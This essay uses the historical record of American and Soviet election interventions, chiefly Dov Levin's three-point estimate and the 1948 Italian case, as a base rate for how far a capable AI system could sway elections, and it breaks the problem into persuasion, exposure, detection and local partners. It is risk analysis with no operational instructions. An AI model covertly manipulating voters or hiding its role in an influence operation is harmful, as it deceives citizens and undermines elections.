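# What the record of foreign election interference implies about AI-driven political manipulation

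## How past interference can inform a forecast about AI

Foreign election interference is an attempt by one country to sway an election in another. It is about as old as competitive national elections. *'George Washington Must Go'* (2014), by the political scientist Dov Levin, recounts that in January 1796 the French foreign minister told his ambassador in the United States to use every means he had to get Washington replaced by a friend of France. Washington retired of his own accord, and the French turned their efforts against John Adams, who won. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union interfered in foreign elections often enough for Levin to study the results statistically. He found that help from either country added about three percentage points, on average, to the aided side's share of the vote.

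The historical record suggests that even states with money, spies and armies usually moved foreign elections by only a few points. This gives us a starting estimate of what to expect from a capable AI system, meaning one that can plan and run a political operation at least as well as a skilled human team. To use that estimate carefully, we need to consider what Levin counted, what his three points measure, and how an AI system would differ from a superpower.

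### What counts as an intervention

Most of the numbers use the definition in Levin (2016), *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*. A partisan electoral intervention occurs when one or more countries deliberately take specific actions, openly or in secret, to help or hurt one side in another country's upcoming election, and those actions carry, or may carry, significant costs for the intervener or the target. In practice, Levin checked whether the intervener meant to help or hurt a side contesting control of the government, and whether the act had a clear cost, either immediate, like a campaign subsidy, or potential, like the prestige a state loses when its public threat fails. The 1969 election in Thailand clearly meets both criteria. The United States secretly gave a Thai party what were probably millions of dollars, and the committee that approved the money recorded the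 party's electoral chances as the reason.

An intervention is overt if the average voter knew before the vote about at least some of the significant acts and their purpose, and covert otherwise.

The test of intent excludes many cases. Britain, France and Israel timed their 1956 attack on Egypt to fall just before an American presidential election, hoping that Washington would be slower to stop them. Levin leaves the attack out because they were not trying to change who won. The test of cost excludes photo opportunities and kind words about a candidate, partly because it is hard to tell whether a gesture that costs nothing was meant to sway an election.

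The definition of partisan intervention also excludes democracy aid, such as election monitors or money for running a fair vote, if it is open to all sides, but includes aid such as training when only one party receives it. General propaganda, such as a state broadcaster's year-round criticism of a rival country, is excluded because it is not trying to elect anyone in particular. Levin counts an operation only if at least part of it fell within twelve months of the election, and he excludes attempts to disrupt or discredit an election as a whole. An influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion while hiding its true source or purpose, therefore qualifies only if it backs a contestant.

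A third related form of interference is tampering with the count. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2022), Levin describes how great powers once bribed the cardinals who chose a pope or the nobles who chose a Polish king. Electorates of millions, with thousands of polling stations, ended such tampering, though he thinks hacking electronic or online voting systems could bring it back. An AI system that was very good at hacking might attack the tally directly, and an average drawn from postwar interventions can't be used to predict how well that would work.

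Interveners have used many methods. The simplest is campaign money, which the Soviet Union supplied in Venezuela in 1958, as Levin notes in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*. Interveners have also aimed public threats and promises directly at voters. American officials warned before Lebanon's 2009 election that aid would stop if the side they opposed won, and in 2000 they promised to lift sanctions on Yugoslavia if Slobodan Milošević lost. Interveners have leaked damaging material about candidates, some of it true and some invented. They have given campaign advice, in one case by secretly flying consultants into Russia in 1996, and have produced campaign material and disinformation while concealing their role. Some have granted larger favours, as when the Soviet Union returned a strategically important military base to Finland before its 1956 election. An AI system could plausibly write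 the messages and give the advice, but it could not offer a concession like the base unless a state backed it.

### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often, or how strongly, something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave an example in McKinsey Quarterly. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there, which is the base rate. If you then learn that she plays professional basketball, you adjust upward from that average.

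Kahneman and Dan Lovallo set out the procedure in a 2003 article that Jason Collins describes in *The outside view*. The forecaster finds a class of similar past cases, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and decides where in that distribution the new case belongs. The spread of outcomes matters as well as the average because, as Levin stresses in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, the effect of an intervention varies from case to case and does not guarantee a win.

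Most of the judgment goes into choosing the class, and the answer can depend on it heavily. Levin once ran his analysis of election results in two versions. One used his own list of electoral interventions. The other used a broader measure of great-power influence, built by other researchers, that lumps some covert electoral interventions together with coups and secret operations to keep friendly governments in power. The broad measure showed no statistically significant effect on the vote, while the narrow one gave the three points. (The two versions did not cover the same number of elections, 463 against 698, so the choice of class may not explain the whole difference.)

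Several reference classes could inform a forecast about AI. Recent online influence operations look more like what an AI system would do, but researchers rarely know how many votes they changed. Campaign advertising has been tested in better experiments, but the people running it are usually citizens who can operate in the open. The great-power interventions are older and stranger, but they have the large advantage that their outcome is measured in actual votes.

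Adjusting the base rate requires asking what produced the past results and whether the same conditions hold in the new case. Levin argues that a great power intervenes only when it feels threatened by one of the contestants and a significant local politician or party agrees to cooperate. He also expects both the great power and its local partner to avoid hopeless races and safe ones. The three-point average therefore describes elections that the interveners chose, usually close ones, and in which they had local help. A forecast for an AI system that lacked such a partner, or that meddled indiscriminately, should start from a lower figure.

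*Review* (Lemke, 2023), a largely admiring assessment of Levin's book on the subject, suggests that the reach and anonymity of social media may mean a foreign power no longer needs a partner. Whether it does depends on what the partner contributes. Levin emphasises knowledge of what moves local voters. If that is the main contribution, an AI system might get much of this knowledge elsewhere, which would strengthen Lemke's point. But if the partner mainly provides a credible candidate and an organisation that can turn out supporters, social media posts are a poor substitute.

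### Vote share, margin and standard deviation

Levin's three points are points of vote share, meaning one side's percentage of the votes. Election reports more often give the margin, the gap between the top two candidates. Each point of vote share that moves from the leader to the rival shrinks the margin by two points, so a three-point shift would erase a six-point lead, turning 53 to 47 percent into 50 to 50.

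A three-point gain in vote share closes a six-point gap only if the points come from the leading candidate. In 1992 Bill Clinton beat George H. W. Bush by 43 percent to 37.4, and most of the remaining votes went to Ross Perot. Moving three points from Clinton to Bush would have put Bush narrowly ahead in the popular vote, but taking them from Perot would have left Bush 2.6 points behind. Bringing new people to the polls is also less efficient than converting the other side's voters. In a 53–47 race, it takes six new voters per hundred to have the same effect as three switchers. By Levin's count, a three-point swing from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the fourteen US presidential elections from 1960 to 2012, if the swing states had moved like the rest of the country. This count assumes that all the votes gained came from the winner, whereas Levin's estimate of the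 effect of interference measures only the aided side's share and does not show whose votes it gained.

A party that goes from 40 percent of the vote to 43 percent has gained three percentage points, but its share of the vote has grown by 7.5 percent.

Persuasion experiments often use another unit, the standard deviation, because they measure attitudes on scales (such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") that differ between studies. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is small compared with the existing differences between people.

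Standard deviations don't convert into votes at a fixed rate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report two chatbot effects in both standard deviations and percentage points, treating the question as a yes-or-no ballot to get the latter. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations corresponded to 21 percentage points, while one of 0.034 corresponded to one point, about half what the first conversion would predict. Some of that discrepancy may be noise, but the units also measure different things. An attitude score reflects every small shift, including one from strong to mild opposition, whereas a ballot reflects only shifts that change someone's vote.

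### Survey experiments and field experiments

In both survey and field experiments, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or not, so any later difference between the groups is due to the message or to chance. In a survey experiment, they recruit participants, show them the message and usually ask for their opinion straight afterwards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements in this setting. In a field experiment, researchers try to reach people with the message during their ordinary lives, and many of them never see it.

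Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in their survey experiment would carry over to unskippable YouTube advertisements. The median estimate was about 14 percent. Estimates ranged from 1 to 60 percent, so even specialists have only a rough idea of how much of the effect is lost outside the experiment.

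A field experiment in New Haven shows why exposure needs its own estimate. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow 2009), a survey of the evidence, describes how Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned encouragements to vote among 29,380 people before a 1998 congressional election. Door-to-door visits raised turnout from 44.8 percent to 47.2 percent, so the campaign achieved a gain of about 2.4 points across everyone the researchers had meant to visit. But the canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households. Among those they reached, the gain was about nine points, which is roughly the effect of a conversation on the doorstep.

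### From persuasion to votes

The same logic gives a simple model for any attempt to persuade voters:

change in vote share = share of voters exposed × average effect on those exposed × fraction of the effect that lasts until election day

If a message reaches one voter in five, shifts those voters by five points on average, and half of the shift lasts, the result moves by half a point.

The first two terms are closely related to the persuasion rate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use to compare studies. If *y* is the share of people who would do what the persuader wants anyway, *e* the share who receive the message, and *f* the persuasion rate, then the share who end up doing it is *y* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y*), because the message can only win over people who would not have done it anyway. In their example, get-out-the-vote mailers raise turnout by one percentage point. Only 10 percent of the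 group received a mailer, and 80 percent were going to vote regardless, so the mailers could win over at most two people in every hundred. They moved one of the two, which is a persuasion rate of 50 percent. The average effect in the model above therefore depends on the audience as well as on the message and the AI system that wrote it, and it shrinks as fewer people are left to persuade.

The last term, persistence, accounts for opinions drifting back. Alexander Coppock, in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, cites a study in which describing a bill as a matter of special interests raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later the gain was 0.41 points, a little under three-fifths of the original. About half the sample had dropped out by then, so the later figure is shaky. Persistence is often the least well measured of the three quantities.

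Because the terms multiply, a weak one holds down the whole product. A system ten times as persuasive as a human campaigner, but heard by a hundredth as many voters, changes fewer votes. A step that limits the result in this way is a bottleneck. The model also leaves out whatever reaches the ballot box by some route other than a message, and whatever the other side does about it. For a capable AI system the candidate bottlenecks are these:

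- Persuasion: the system has to change the minds of the people it reaches, many of whom will have settled on a side long before.
- Exposure: it has to reach them in the first place, against everything else that competes for their attention.
- Local partners: it may need a party, candidate or network inside the country to supply knowledge, organisation and a name on the ballot.
- Detection: platforms or security services may shut an operation down once they trace it, and voters who resent foreign help may desert the side that received it, which is known as backlash.
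- Material resources: several past interventions ran on money, trade or territory, which a system without a state or a rich backer may not have.
- Opponents who respond: rival campaigns and governments will answer, quite possibly with AI systems of their own.

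## The 117 American and Soviet interventions of 1946 to 2000

Levin's three-point estimate comes from comparing elections in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) took sides and elections in which neither did. Levin first listed the national elections that decided who would govern an independent country of more than 100,000 people, then kept only the competitive ones. Broadly, an election counted as competitive if more than one party or candidate ran and the largest won less than 75 percent of the vote. That left 938 elections in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000.

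Levin then found 117 interventions, 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian, in 60 countries. Twelve were in Italy, eight by the United States and four by the Soviet Union. Dividing 117 by 938 gives one in eight, but Levin reports one in nine because both powers intervened in seven of the elections, on opposite sides, and four other interventions took place in elections that failed his test of competition. That leaves 106 elections, or 11.3 percent of the 938.

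### How Levin found the covert cases

Voters did not know about 75 of the 117 interventions, so Levin could not compile the whole list from newspapers. For the American cases, he started from two compilations of alleged CIA activity, one by a critic of US foreign policy and one by a former CIA agent. He thought both had clear biases and some dubious sources, so he checked each entry against better evidence. He then added cases from congressional investigations of the CIA, declassified histories, memoirs and the State Department's published records.

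His main Soviet source was the Mitrokhin Archive. Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, spent twelve years summarising secret files and later smuggled his summaries to the West.

Levin included a covert case only if he had at least one of four kinds of evidence: an official admission by the intervener, government documents (or reliable research based on them), testimony from an official who took part in or witnessed the operation, or reporting by a journalist with a strong record and good government sources. He stopped at 2000 to allow time for secret interventions to become known.

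Levin's need for evidence also explains why he covers only two countries. A worldwide list would require research in dozens of state archives, many of them closed to foreigners. China has had no leak comparable to the Mitrokhin archive, and Britain and France have released far less about their covert activities than the United States has. Some elections that Levin treats as free of interference may therefore have involved intervention by France, Britain or another country. Including them in his comparison group would tend to make the effect of intervention look smaller than it was.

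### A threatened interest and a willing partner

The first of Levin's two conditions for intervention is that a contestant threatens the great power's interests and is unlikely to compromise, either out of conviction or because their supporters would not allow it. If the great power expected to bargain with that contestant after the election, it would have less reason to meddle beforehand. The second condition is a willing local partner. Great powers have rarely been able to create a serious party where none existed, and have usually managed at most to persuade existing parties to unite behind one candidate.

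The Venezuelan election of 1958 shows how much an intervention depends on a willing local partner. The Eisenhower administration discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly intervening, but stayed out because the other major candidate felt sure of winning and turned down its offer of help. Accepting such help has drawbacks, since voters may come to resent a party's foreign connections and the intervener often wants policy concessions in return. A likely winner therefore has little reason to accept, and a great power has little reason to antagonise the next government by backing a likely loser.

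Officials have often justified their interference by claiming, seldom correctly, that the other superpower was already interfering. Levin made a special effort to look for a rival operation whenever he confirmed an intervention, but found only the seven elections in which both superpowers intervened.

### What the regression measures

To estimate the effect on votes, Levin used a regression, a formula fitted to past data, that predicts the vote share of the party in power. He took it from the political scientists Timothy Hellwig and David Samuels, who study how the economy affects voting, and added a term for foreign help:

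incumbent's vote share = *b* × intervention + controls

Levin codes intervention as +1 if a great power helped the incumbent, −1 if it helped a challenger and 0 if it did neither. He excludes the seven elections in which both sides received help. The controls include the incumbent's previous vote share, economic growth, openness to trade, the number of parties, national income, region, and whether a sitting president was running again. Excluding elections with missing data leaves 698 elections in 121 countries.

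The estimate for *b* is 3.19. If the formula gives a governing party 42 percent without foreign involvement, it gives 45.2 percent when a great power helps that party and 38.8 percent when the power helps a challenger.

This coding assumes that intervention helps incumbents and challengers equally. It also always measures the outcome as the incumbent's vote share, even in the nearly half of cases where the great power backed a challenger. In those cases, the three points are votes the incumbent lost, and the challenger may not have gained all of them.

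By Levin's estimates, foreign help was worth about as much as the difference between a recession and a boom. Each percentage point of economic growth is worth about 0.4 points to the incumbent. At that rate, Jimmy Carter would have received about 3.4 points more in 1980 if the economy had been growing by 6.6 percent, as it was when Ronald Reagan sought re-election in 1984, instead of shrinking by 1.9 percent.

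Levin's estimate changes little under other formulas. Leaving out elections with signs of significant fraud gives 3.1 points, and a different voting model gives 3.4. Comparing each country only with itself at other times gives 3.0. This comparison removes the effect of any lasting difference between the countries that great powers target and those they ignore. The estimates for American interventions (3.1) and Soviet or Russian ones (3.3) are nearly identical, but the second rests on so few cases that the true effect could easily be zero.

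### How precise the estimates are

Each estimate has a standard error, which indicates how far it is likely to be off by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The intervals below are calculated from the estimates and standard errors that Levin reports.

| Type of intervention | Effect on vote share (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
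|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.19 | 1.23 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Overt only | 5.42 | 2.28 | 1.0 to 9.9 |
| Covert only | 2.26 | 1.43 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Overt and covert combined | −10.13 | 6.10 | −22.1 to 1.8 |
| All, matched sample of 139 elections | 3.52 | 1.35 | 0.9 to 6.2 |

The data therefore support a positive average effect, but it could be less than one point or more than five. For covert interventions alone, the interval includes zero.

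Levin concludes that overt interventions work better than covert ones. The gap between the two estimates is large, at 3.2 points, but both estimates are uncertain. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is √(2.28² + 1.43²), or about 2.7, and the 95 percent interval runs from −2.1 to 8.4. The gap would be statistically significant only if the errors had a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more, which is unlikely for two separate groups of elections. It is quite possible that overt and covert help are equally effective.

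The result also depends on how Levin classifies ten interventions that had both public and secret parts. He puts them in a separate category, with an estimated loss of ten points. He suspects that the candidates who needed both kinds of help were unusually weak. Boris Yeltsin, for example, was polling at 8 percent before the United States intervened for him in 1996, though he went on to win. When Levin counts the ten as overt, the estimated effect of overt interventions falls to 4.4 points, and its interval just includes zero.

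Even a well-established gap would not show that a covert operation should have been public, because the overt cases were probably easier from the start. Levin expects interveners to go public when their local partner thinks voters will respond well, and to act covertly when the partner fears a backlash. The party that received American money in Thailand in 1969 insisted on secrecy because a leak "would destroy them". In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed the United States to help him openly.

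In his dissertation, Levin also tried to compare methods, but he had too few cases to rank them individually. He found only 14 uses of dirty tricks, for instance, and more than half of those came alongside secret campaign money. When he sorted the methods into two broad groups, acts that changed the conditions of the election, such as foreign aid, threats and concessions, had somewhat larger effects than acts that helped the campaign itself, such as funding, advice and dirty tricks. He estimates the effect of campaign help at around 1.5 to 2 points. That lower figure may be more relevant to an AI system without a state behind it, although the comparison is rough.

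### Four elections, with and without help

To illustrate his results, Levin estimates what the incumbent's vote share would have been in four elections if the great power had stayed out.

| Election | Intervener and aided side | Incumbent's actual share | Estimated share without intervention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany 1972 | USSR, incumbent | 45.8 | 43.6 | 2.2 |
| India 1977 | USSR, incumbent | 34.5 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
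| Israel 1992 | US, challenger | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| Yugoslavia 2000 | US, challenger | 38.2 | 43.4 | 5.2 |

Some of these interventions appear to have had large political consequences. In West Germany, Willy Brandt's Social Democrats finished five seats ahead of the Christian Democrats, and Levin estimates that they would have finished twenty behind without Soviet help. In Israel, the left-wing opposition won a majority of one seat. Levin estimates that Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir's party would have won five or six more of the parliament's 120 seats if the United States had not opposed him. In Yugoslavia, Vojislav Kostunica beat Slobodan Milošević in the first round with 51.7 percent of the vote. Levin estimates that he would have won 46.5 percent without American help, too little to win in that round, and thinks Milošević might then have stolen the election, as he had done before. Soviet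 help made no such difference in India, where it saved Indira Gandhi's Congress party perhaps eleven seats while the party lost more than 150.

But the size of each effect comes from the average, not from evidence about that particular election. Levin used the formula to predict the incumbent's share with the intervention, predicted it again with the intervention term set to zero, and subtracted the difference from the real result. In a formula like this one, that difference is the intervention term's coefficient. Both Soviet operations were covert, so each gets about 2.2 points, and both American ones get a little over five. India's figure doesn't depend on how much Moscow spent there.

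The examples therefore show what the average effect would mean in a close race, but they can't confirm the estimate of that effect, and they are subject to the same uncertainty. The claim that help from abroad saved Brandt depends on the estimate for covert help, whose interval includes zero. The claim about Kostunica is stronger, because losing only 1.7 points would have put him below 50 percent, and nearly all of the interval for overt help lies above 1.7 points. But the calculation doesn't show that Yugoslavia was an average case.

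Evidence from within a single election provides a better test. In his dissertation, Levin used exit polls and similar material to examine four interventions this way, and concluded that they supported his argument.

### Founding elections

The average also includes founding elections, the first competitive elections after a period of authoritarian rule, in which intervention seems to have hurt the side it was meant to help. In *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter of his 2020 book *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, Levin reports that intervention in founding elections reduced the aided side's vote share by an average of 6.7 points. In later elections, according to his dissertation, it raised that share by an average of 3.2 points.

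Levin had predicted that help would be less useful in founding elections because local politicians cannot learn from a recent vote what the public wants and how to campaign. A great power that relies on their advice may then choose the wrong approach. His clearest example is Argentina in 1946, where the United States openly opposed Juan Perón and published a document against him known as the Blue Book. Perón won 53.7 percent of the vote. Levin's model estimates that he would have won 47.2 percent without the American intervention, narrowly behind his rival. Perón's movement apparently agreed that the intervention had helped him. When the Peronists returned to presidential politics in 1973, they tried to campaign against an alleged American plot and even to reuse some of the old posters.

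Another possible explanation is that some of the parties great powers help in founding elections are inexperienced democratic parties facing an entrenched regime, and they might have done badly anyway. Levin also has to drop the control for previous vote share in this analysis, because a country's first election has no earlier result. That makes it harder to tell whether a party did badly because it was weak or because the intervention hurt it.

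About a fifth of the interventions took place in founding elections. If we take both averages at face value and weight them by how common each kind of election was, the typical effect of intervention falls to roughly 1.3 points. The three-point figure is best read as an estimate for countries whose voters and politicians already have some experience of competitive elections.

### Did the help cause the gain?

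Great powers choose which elections to intervene in, and according to Levin's own theory they prefer close ones, which could distort his estimate. Suppose a government that won 50 percent last time is heading for 43 percent because of a scandal. The formula includes the previous result and the economy but neither the scandal nor the opinion polls, so it might predict 48 percent. If a great power backs the challenger, the five-point gap will look like an effect of its help, and if it backs the government, the gap will make its help look useless or harmful.

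Levin found that interveners backed incumbents 52 percent of the time and challengers 48 percent, so these errors may largely cancel out in the average. If they did not, we might expect help for challengers to look more effective than help for incumbents. Levin tested this and found some evidence of it, but the difference disappeared in several versions of the test that excluded fraudulent elections. This is mildly reassuring but does not prove that the errors cancel out.

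The effect of an intervention is harder to isolate when it depends on a willing partner. A party that can attract a superpower's support may also have better organisers, richer domestic donors or a more appealing leader. These advantages would raise its vote even without foreign money. Comparing elections within the same country does not remove them, because a party's strengths change over time.

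Levin responds mainly to the suspicion that great powers back likely winners. He points out that likely winners tend to refuse help, as in Venezuela. He also uses matching, which compares elections that had an intervention with similar ones that did not and drops elections without a close match. This cuts the sample from 698 elections to 139 and slightly raises the estimated effect, to 3.5 points, which makes it unlikely that the result comes from comparing landslides with close races.

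But matching can only account for factors the researcher has measured. Levin could match on economic growth but not on the mood of the electorate or the quality of a party's organisation. Even on the measured factors, matching reduced the imbalance between the two groups only from 0.62 to 0.40, on an index where 0 means they are alike and 1 means they have nothing in common. Levin says that matching alone can't solve the selection problem.

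Missing cases could also distort the result if successful covert operations are more likely to become known than failures. Levin replies that the interveners had no control over many of his sources. Mitrokhin revealed the failed Soviet operation in India, a Senate investigation revealed a failed American one in Iran in 1980, and a former CIA agent's unauthorised memoir revealed another in Indonesia in 1955.

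Levin also argues that missing cases would make his estimate too low, because counting an undiscovered intervention as an election without one shrinks the measured difference between the two groups. To check how much a few missing cases might matter, he removed up to about 5 percent of the known covert cases, in every possible combination, and re-estimated each model some 60,000 times. On average the results barely changed.

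The blurring argument works if the missing operations were about as successful as the known ones, but not if most of them failed. If 25 covert interventions remain undiscovered and none of them moved any votes, adding them to the 75 known cases would lower the average covert effect from 2.3 points to 1.7. Levin's simulation doesn't address this possibility, because it only removes cases from the known list. Still, his list does include failures, and the number of undiscovered failures would have to be large to change the overall result.

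### Newer data and rival counts

Levin (2025), in *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, extended the dataset to 2014 and rechecked the earlier years for missed interventions. The new version covers 25.5 percent more time and has 37.4 percent more cases, which implies about 161 interventions. At the old pace, the fourteen added years would have contributed about 30 cases, but the total rose by about 44. Either interventions became more frequent after 2000, the recheck found older ones, or both. When Levin repeated one of his main analyses on the larger dataset, he found no sign that the effects had changed after the Cold War. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024) credits him with identifying more than 180 interventions since the Second World War and still gives an average effect of 3 percent. The higher count may include cases after 2014.

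Levin made these re-estimates himself. He has made his data and code public, but an independent team's review of how the doubtful cases were coded would add more confidence than further estimates from him. The broader measure of superpower influence mentioned earlier is too imprecise to serve as a check. Levin reports an effect of 2.3 points for it, with a standard error of 2.3, so the interval includes both zero and his own estimate of 3.2.

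Other researchers have built datasets for different purposes. Bubeck and Marinov's *Rules and Allies* (2019) covers more than 300 elections in over 100 countries and finds foreign intervention in more than half of them. It counts efforts to make an election cleaner as well as efforts to help a candidate, and considers a wider set of interveners. Political Science Now's *Process or Candidate* reports that an article by the same researchers gives a rate of one election in three. The share of elections with foreign interference can be a ninth, a third or more than half, depending on what counts as interference, and none of these figures measures how many votes changed.

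It is also difficult to estimate effects on votes from studies that count successes. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* identifies more than 60 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, by methods that ranged from helping political parties to backing coups. The attempts replaced the country's leadership only 39 percent of the time, according to War on the Rocks, and most of the successes, including secret support for parties in France and Italy, were in countries already allied with the United States. We can infer little about elections from a low success rate for coups, though, and a party that wins with foreign money might have won without it.

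The same difficulty arises in a study of Russia. Way and Casey (2018), in *Russian Foreign Election Interventions Since 1991*, list 27 Russian interventions, including some aimed at referendums or at a party's computers. Fourteen had outcomes at least partly favourable to Russia, but the researchers saw some evidence that Russia influenced the result in only five, an assessment they call subjective. In the eleven cases up to 2014, all in former Soviet republics, Russia got the outcome it wanted four times, and Way and Casey could plausibly attribute only one of those, Ukraine in 1994, to its help. Russian television, which reached much of the country, gave the challenger Leonid Kuchma coverage that the president's control of Ukrainian stations had denied him. Their count is in slight tension with Levin's average but does not contradict it, because an extra two or three points will often leave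 the result unchanged and would be hard to detect in a single election.

### The base rate

When a great power helps a willing partner in an established electoral system, a fair central estimate of the effect is about three points of vote share, though the true average could plausibly be anywhere from just under one point to five and a half. The estimate for covert operations is lower, at about two points, with a plausible average between slightly below zero and five. Selection effects and undiscovered failures are reasons to lean towards the lower half of both ranges.

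Those are ranges for the average, and individual elections will vary more. Nobody knows how much more, because nobody can observe the same election with and without foreign help. As an illustration, suppose that the true effect varies between elections with a standard deviation of three points, about as large as the average. After also allowing for uncertainty about the covert average, roughly two-thirds of covert interventions would fall between a loss of one point and a gain of five and a half, so a single covert operation would have a real chance of hurting the side it was meant to help.

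## American money and threats in Italy and Chile

Historians know far more about the American interventions in Italy in 1948 and in Chile in 1964 and 1970 than about most of the 117 that Levin counted. Declassified files and a Senate investigation show who paid whom and what American officials expected the money to achieve. With that detail we can ask what money, threats and propaganda each contributed, which an average across all the interventions doesn't show.

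### Italy, 1948

In Italy's first national election after the Second World War, in June 1946, the Christian Democrats won 35.2 percent of the vote, while the Socialists and Communists won 39.6 percent between them. The three parties governed together until May 1947, when the Christian Democratic prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, resigned and formed a new government without the left. According to Miller's *Taking Off the Gloves* (1983), De Gasperi had concluded that he had to exclude the left to get full American support. The Socialists and Communists then formed a joint list, the Popular Democratic Front, for the election of 18 April 1948. In January, the American ambassador, James Dunn, warned Washington that all signs pointed to a massive victory for the left.

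Much of the American response was public and relied on Italy's need for aid. Planners in Washington believed the Italian economy would collapse without more help before money arrived from the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. On 15 March, a State Department spokesman threatened to end all aid if the Communists won. The embassy reported that Italians were discounting the threat, so Secretary of State George Marshall repeated it. The Justice Department announced it would refuse immigration visas to Communist Party members, a serious matter in southern Italy, which depended on emigration and money from relatives abroad.

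American officials advertised the rewards of friendship too. Dunn greeted every hundredth ship carrying American supplies at the dockside. President Truman handed over 29 merchant ships at a White House ceremony, which an Italian film crew recorded. By early April, about 5 million Italians a week were watching American documentaries and government films. The United States, Britain and France also called for Trieste, which Yugoslavia claimed as well, to be returned to Italy. Stalin had to oppose either Italy's claim or that of his Yugoslav ally. He denounced the proposal, at the Italian Communists' expense.

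Private citizens joined in. Generoso Pope, who published an Italian-language newspaper in New York, urged Italian Americans to write to relatives in Italy about the benefits of American life and the dangers of communism. His paper supplied form letters for them to copy, and they sent more than a million letters. Miller considers this probably the most effective private effort. The Italian Foreign Office asked for more letters, with specific endorsements of the anti-Communist parties.

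The secret campaign began on 8 March, less than six weeks before the vote, when the National Security Council authorised the CIA to fund the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, who had broken away from the Socialists the year before. Truman overruled the objections of the CIA's own lawyer. Miller puts the funding in the millions of dollars, and the United States also secretly shipped arms to the government. LSE (2018) adds that the Americans used black propaganda, which hides or falsifies its source.

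Officials worried that voters would resent so much attention. They rejected a proposed tour by Frank Sinatra and other prominent Italian Americans as too heavy-handed. Earlier in the year, the arrival of extra US Marines in the Mediterranean had given the Communists a propaganda opportunity, and De Gasperi had helped the Americans by saying that their ships visited only with his government's consent. The open campaign later lost support. A declassified American history released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government documents, describes a view in 1953 that involving the United States in Italian politics only helped the Communists.

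### What won the Italian election

The Christian Democrats won 48.5 percent of the vote and an absolute majority in parliament. The Popular Front won 31 percent and a list led by the Social Democrats won 7.1 percent. Their combined share was only slightly below the left's share in 1946. The bigger change was on the right, where the Liberals and the populist Common Man's Front had won about 12 percent between them on separate lists in 1946 but won less than 4 percent on a joint list in 1948. These totals can't show how individual voters moved, but they suggest that the Christian Democrats gained more by uniting anti-Communist voters than by winning over left-wing ones.

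Miller judges that three things were critical: American economic aid, backed by the promise of the Marshall Plan; the Catholic Church; and De Gasperi's skilful use of the Communist issue. Pope Pius XII presented the election as a choice between Catholicism and Communist atheism, and the Church mobilised even cloistered nuns to vote. Catholic Action, its mass organisation of lay members, supplied the Christian Democrats' local campaign workers. The party borrowed so much of its organisation from the Church that the two are hard to separate as explanations for the result.

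The Communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia on 25 February gave De Gasperi his chief example of what might happen in Italy. Dunn made his gloomy forecasts in January, before the coup, so they are a poor guide to how the left would have done in April without American interference. The timing doesn't help us separate the causes either, because the coup, the Church's mobilisation, the American threats and most of the letters all fell within about two months.

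Miller does not think the secret money was critical. The Christian Democrats used theirs well, but the Social Democrats also received large sums and, in his view, lost badly. Comparing the two parties is the closest the election comes to a controlled test, since both took covert American money in the same campaign but only the Christian Democrats had the Church's support. The comparison is still rough because the Social Democrats were a new party, with no earlier national result to show how they would have done without the money.

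Mistry argues in *Re-thinking American intervention in the 1948 Italian election* (2016) that the American effort was improvised, poorly coordinated and influenced by Italians, and that the result created a "perception of success" that hid these problems. He had argued in *The case for political warfare* (2006) that American planners overlooked how crucial the Italians' own contribution was. If he is right, officials' confidence afterwards is weak evidence that their methods worked.

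Some statistical evidence suggests that American media could change how Italians voted. *Electoral Effects of U.S. Soft Power* finds that greater exposure to American films during the Cold War raised the vote of the main party the United States endorsed and lowered the Communist vote by a corresponding amount, while other parties' shares did not change. Like Levin's within-country comparison, the study accounts for lasting differences between places. It also uses an instrumental variable, a source of variation in film exposure that should not affect votes in any other way. But because it covers Hollywood's influence in Cold War Italy generally, it can't be used to measure how much the 1948 campaign achieved.

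The Christian Democrats gained 13 points between the two elections, more than twice Levin's average effect for overt interventions, so American help probably explains only part of the rise. They finished 17.5 points ahead of the Popular Front. If American help added five points, they would still have come first without it, but they might not have won an absolute majority of seats. They won 305 seats and needed 288. If seats had fallen in proportion to votes, they would have lost their majority with a vote share about three points lower.

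### Chile, 1964

*How Effective Are Covert Operations?* (Lockhart, 2019) describes how the White House aide Ralph Dungan directed the CIA to use the methods it had used in Italy in Chile's presidential election of September 1964. American officials also planned to provide Italian Christian Democratic organisers as campaign advisers.

Their candidate was Eduardo Frei, the leader of Chile's reformist Christian Democrats. His main opponent was Salvador Allende, a Marxist whose coalition included the Socialists and Communists. Allende had lost the 1958 election by less than three percentage points. If no candidate won a majority, the Chilean Congress would choose between the top two, but by tradition it chose the one with more votes.

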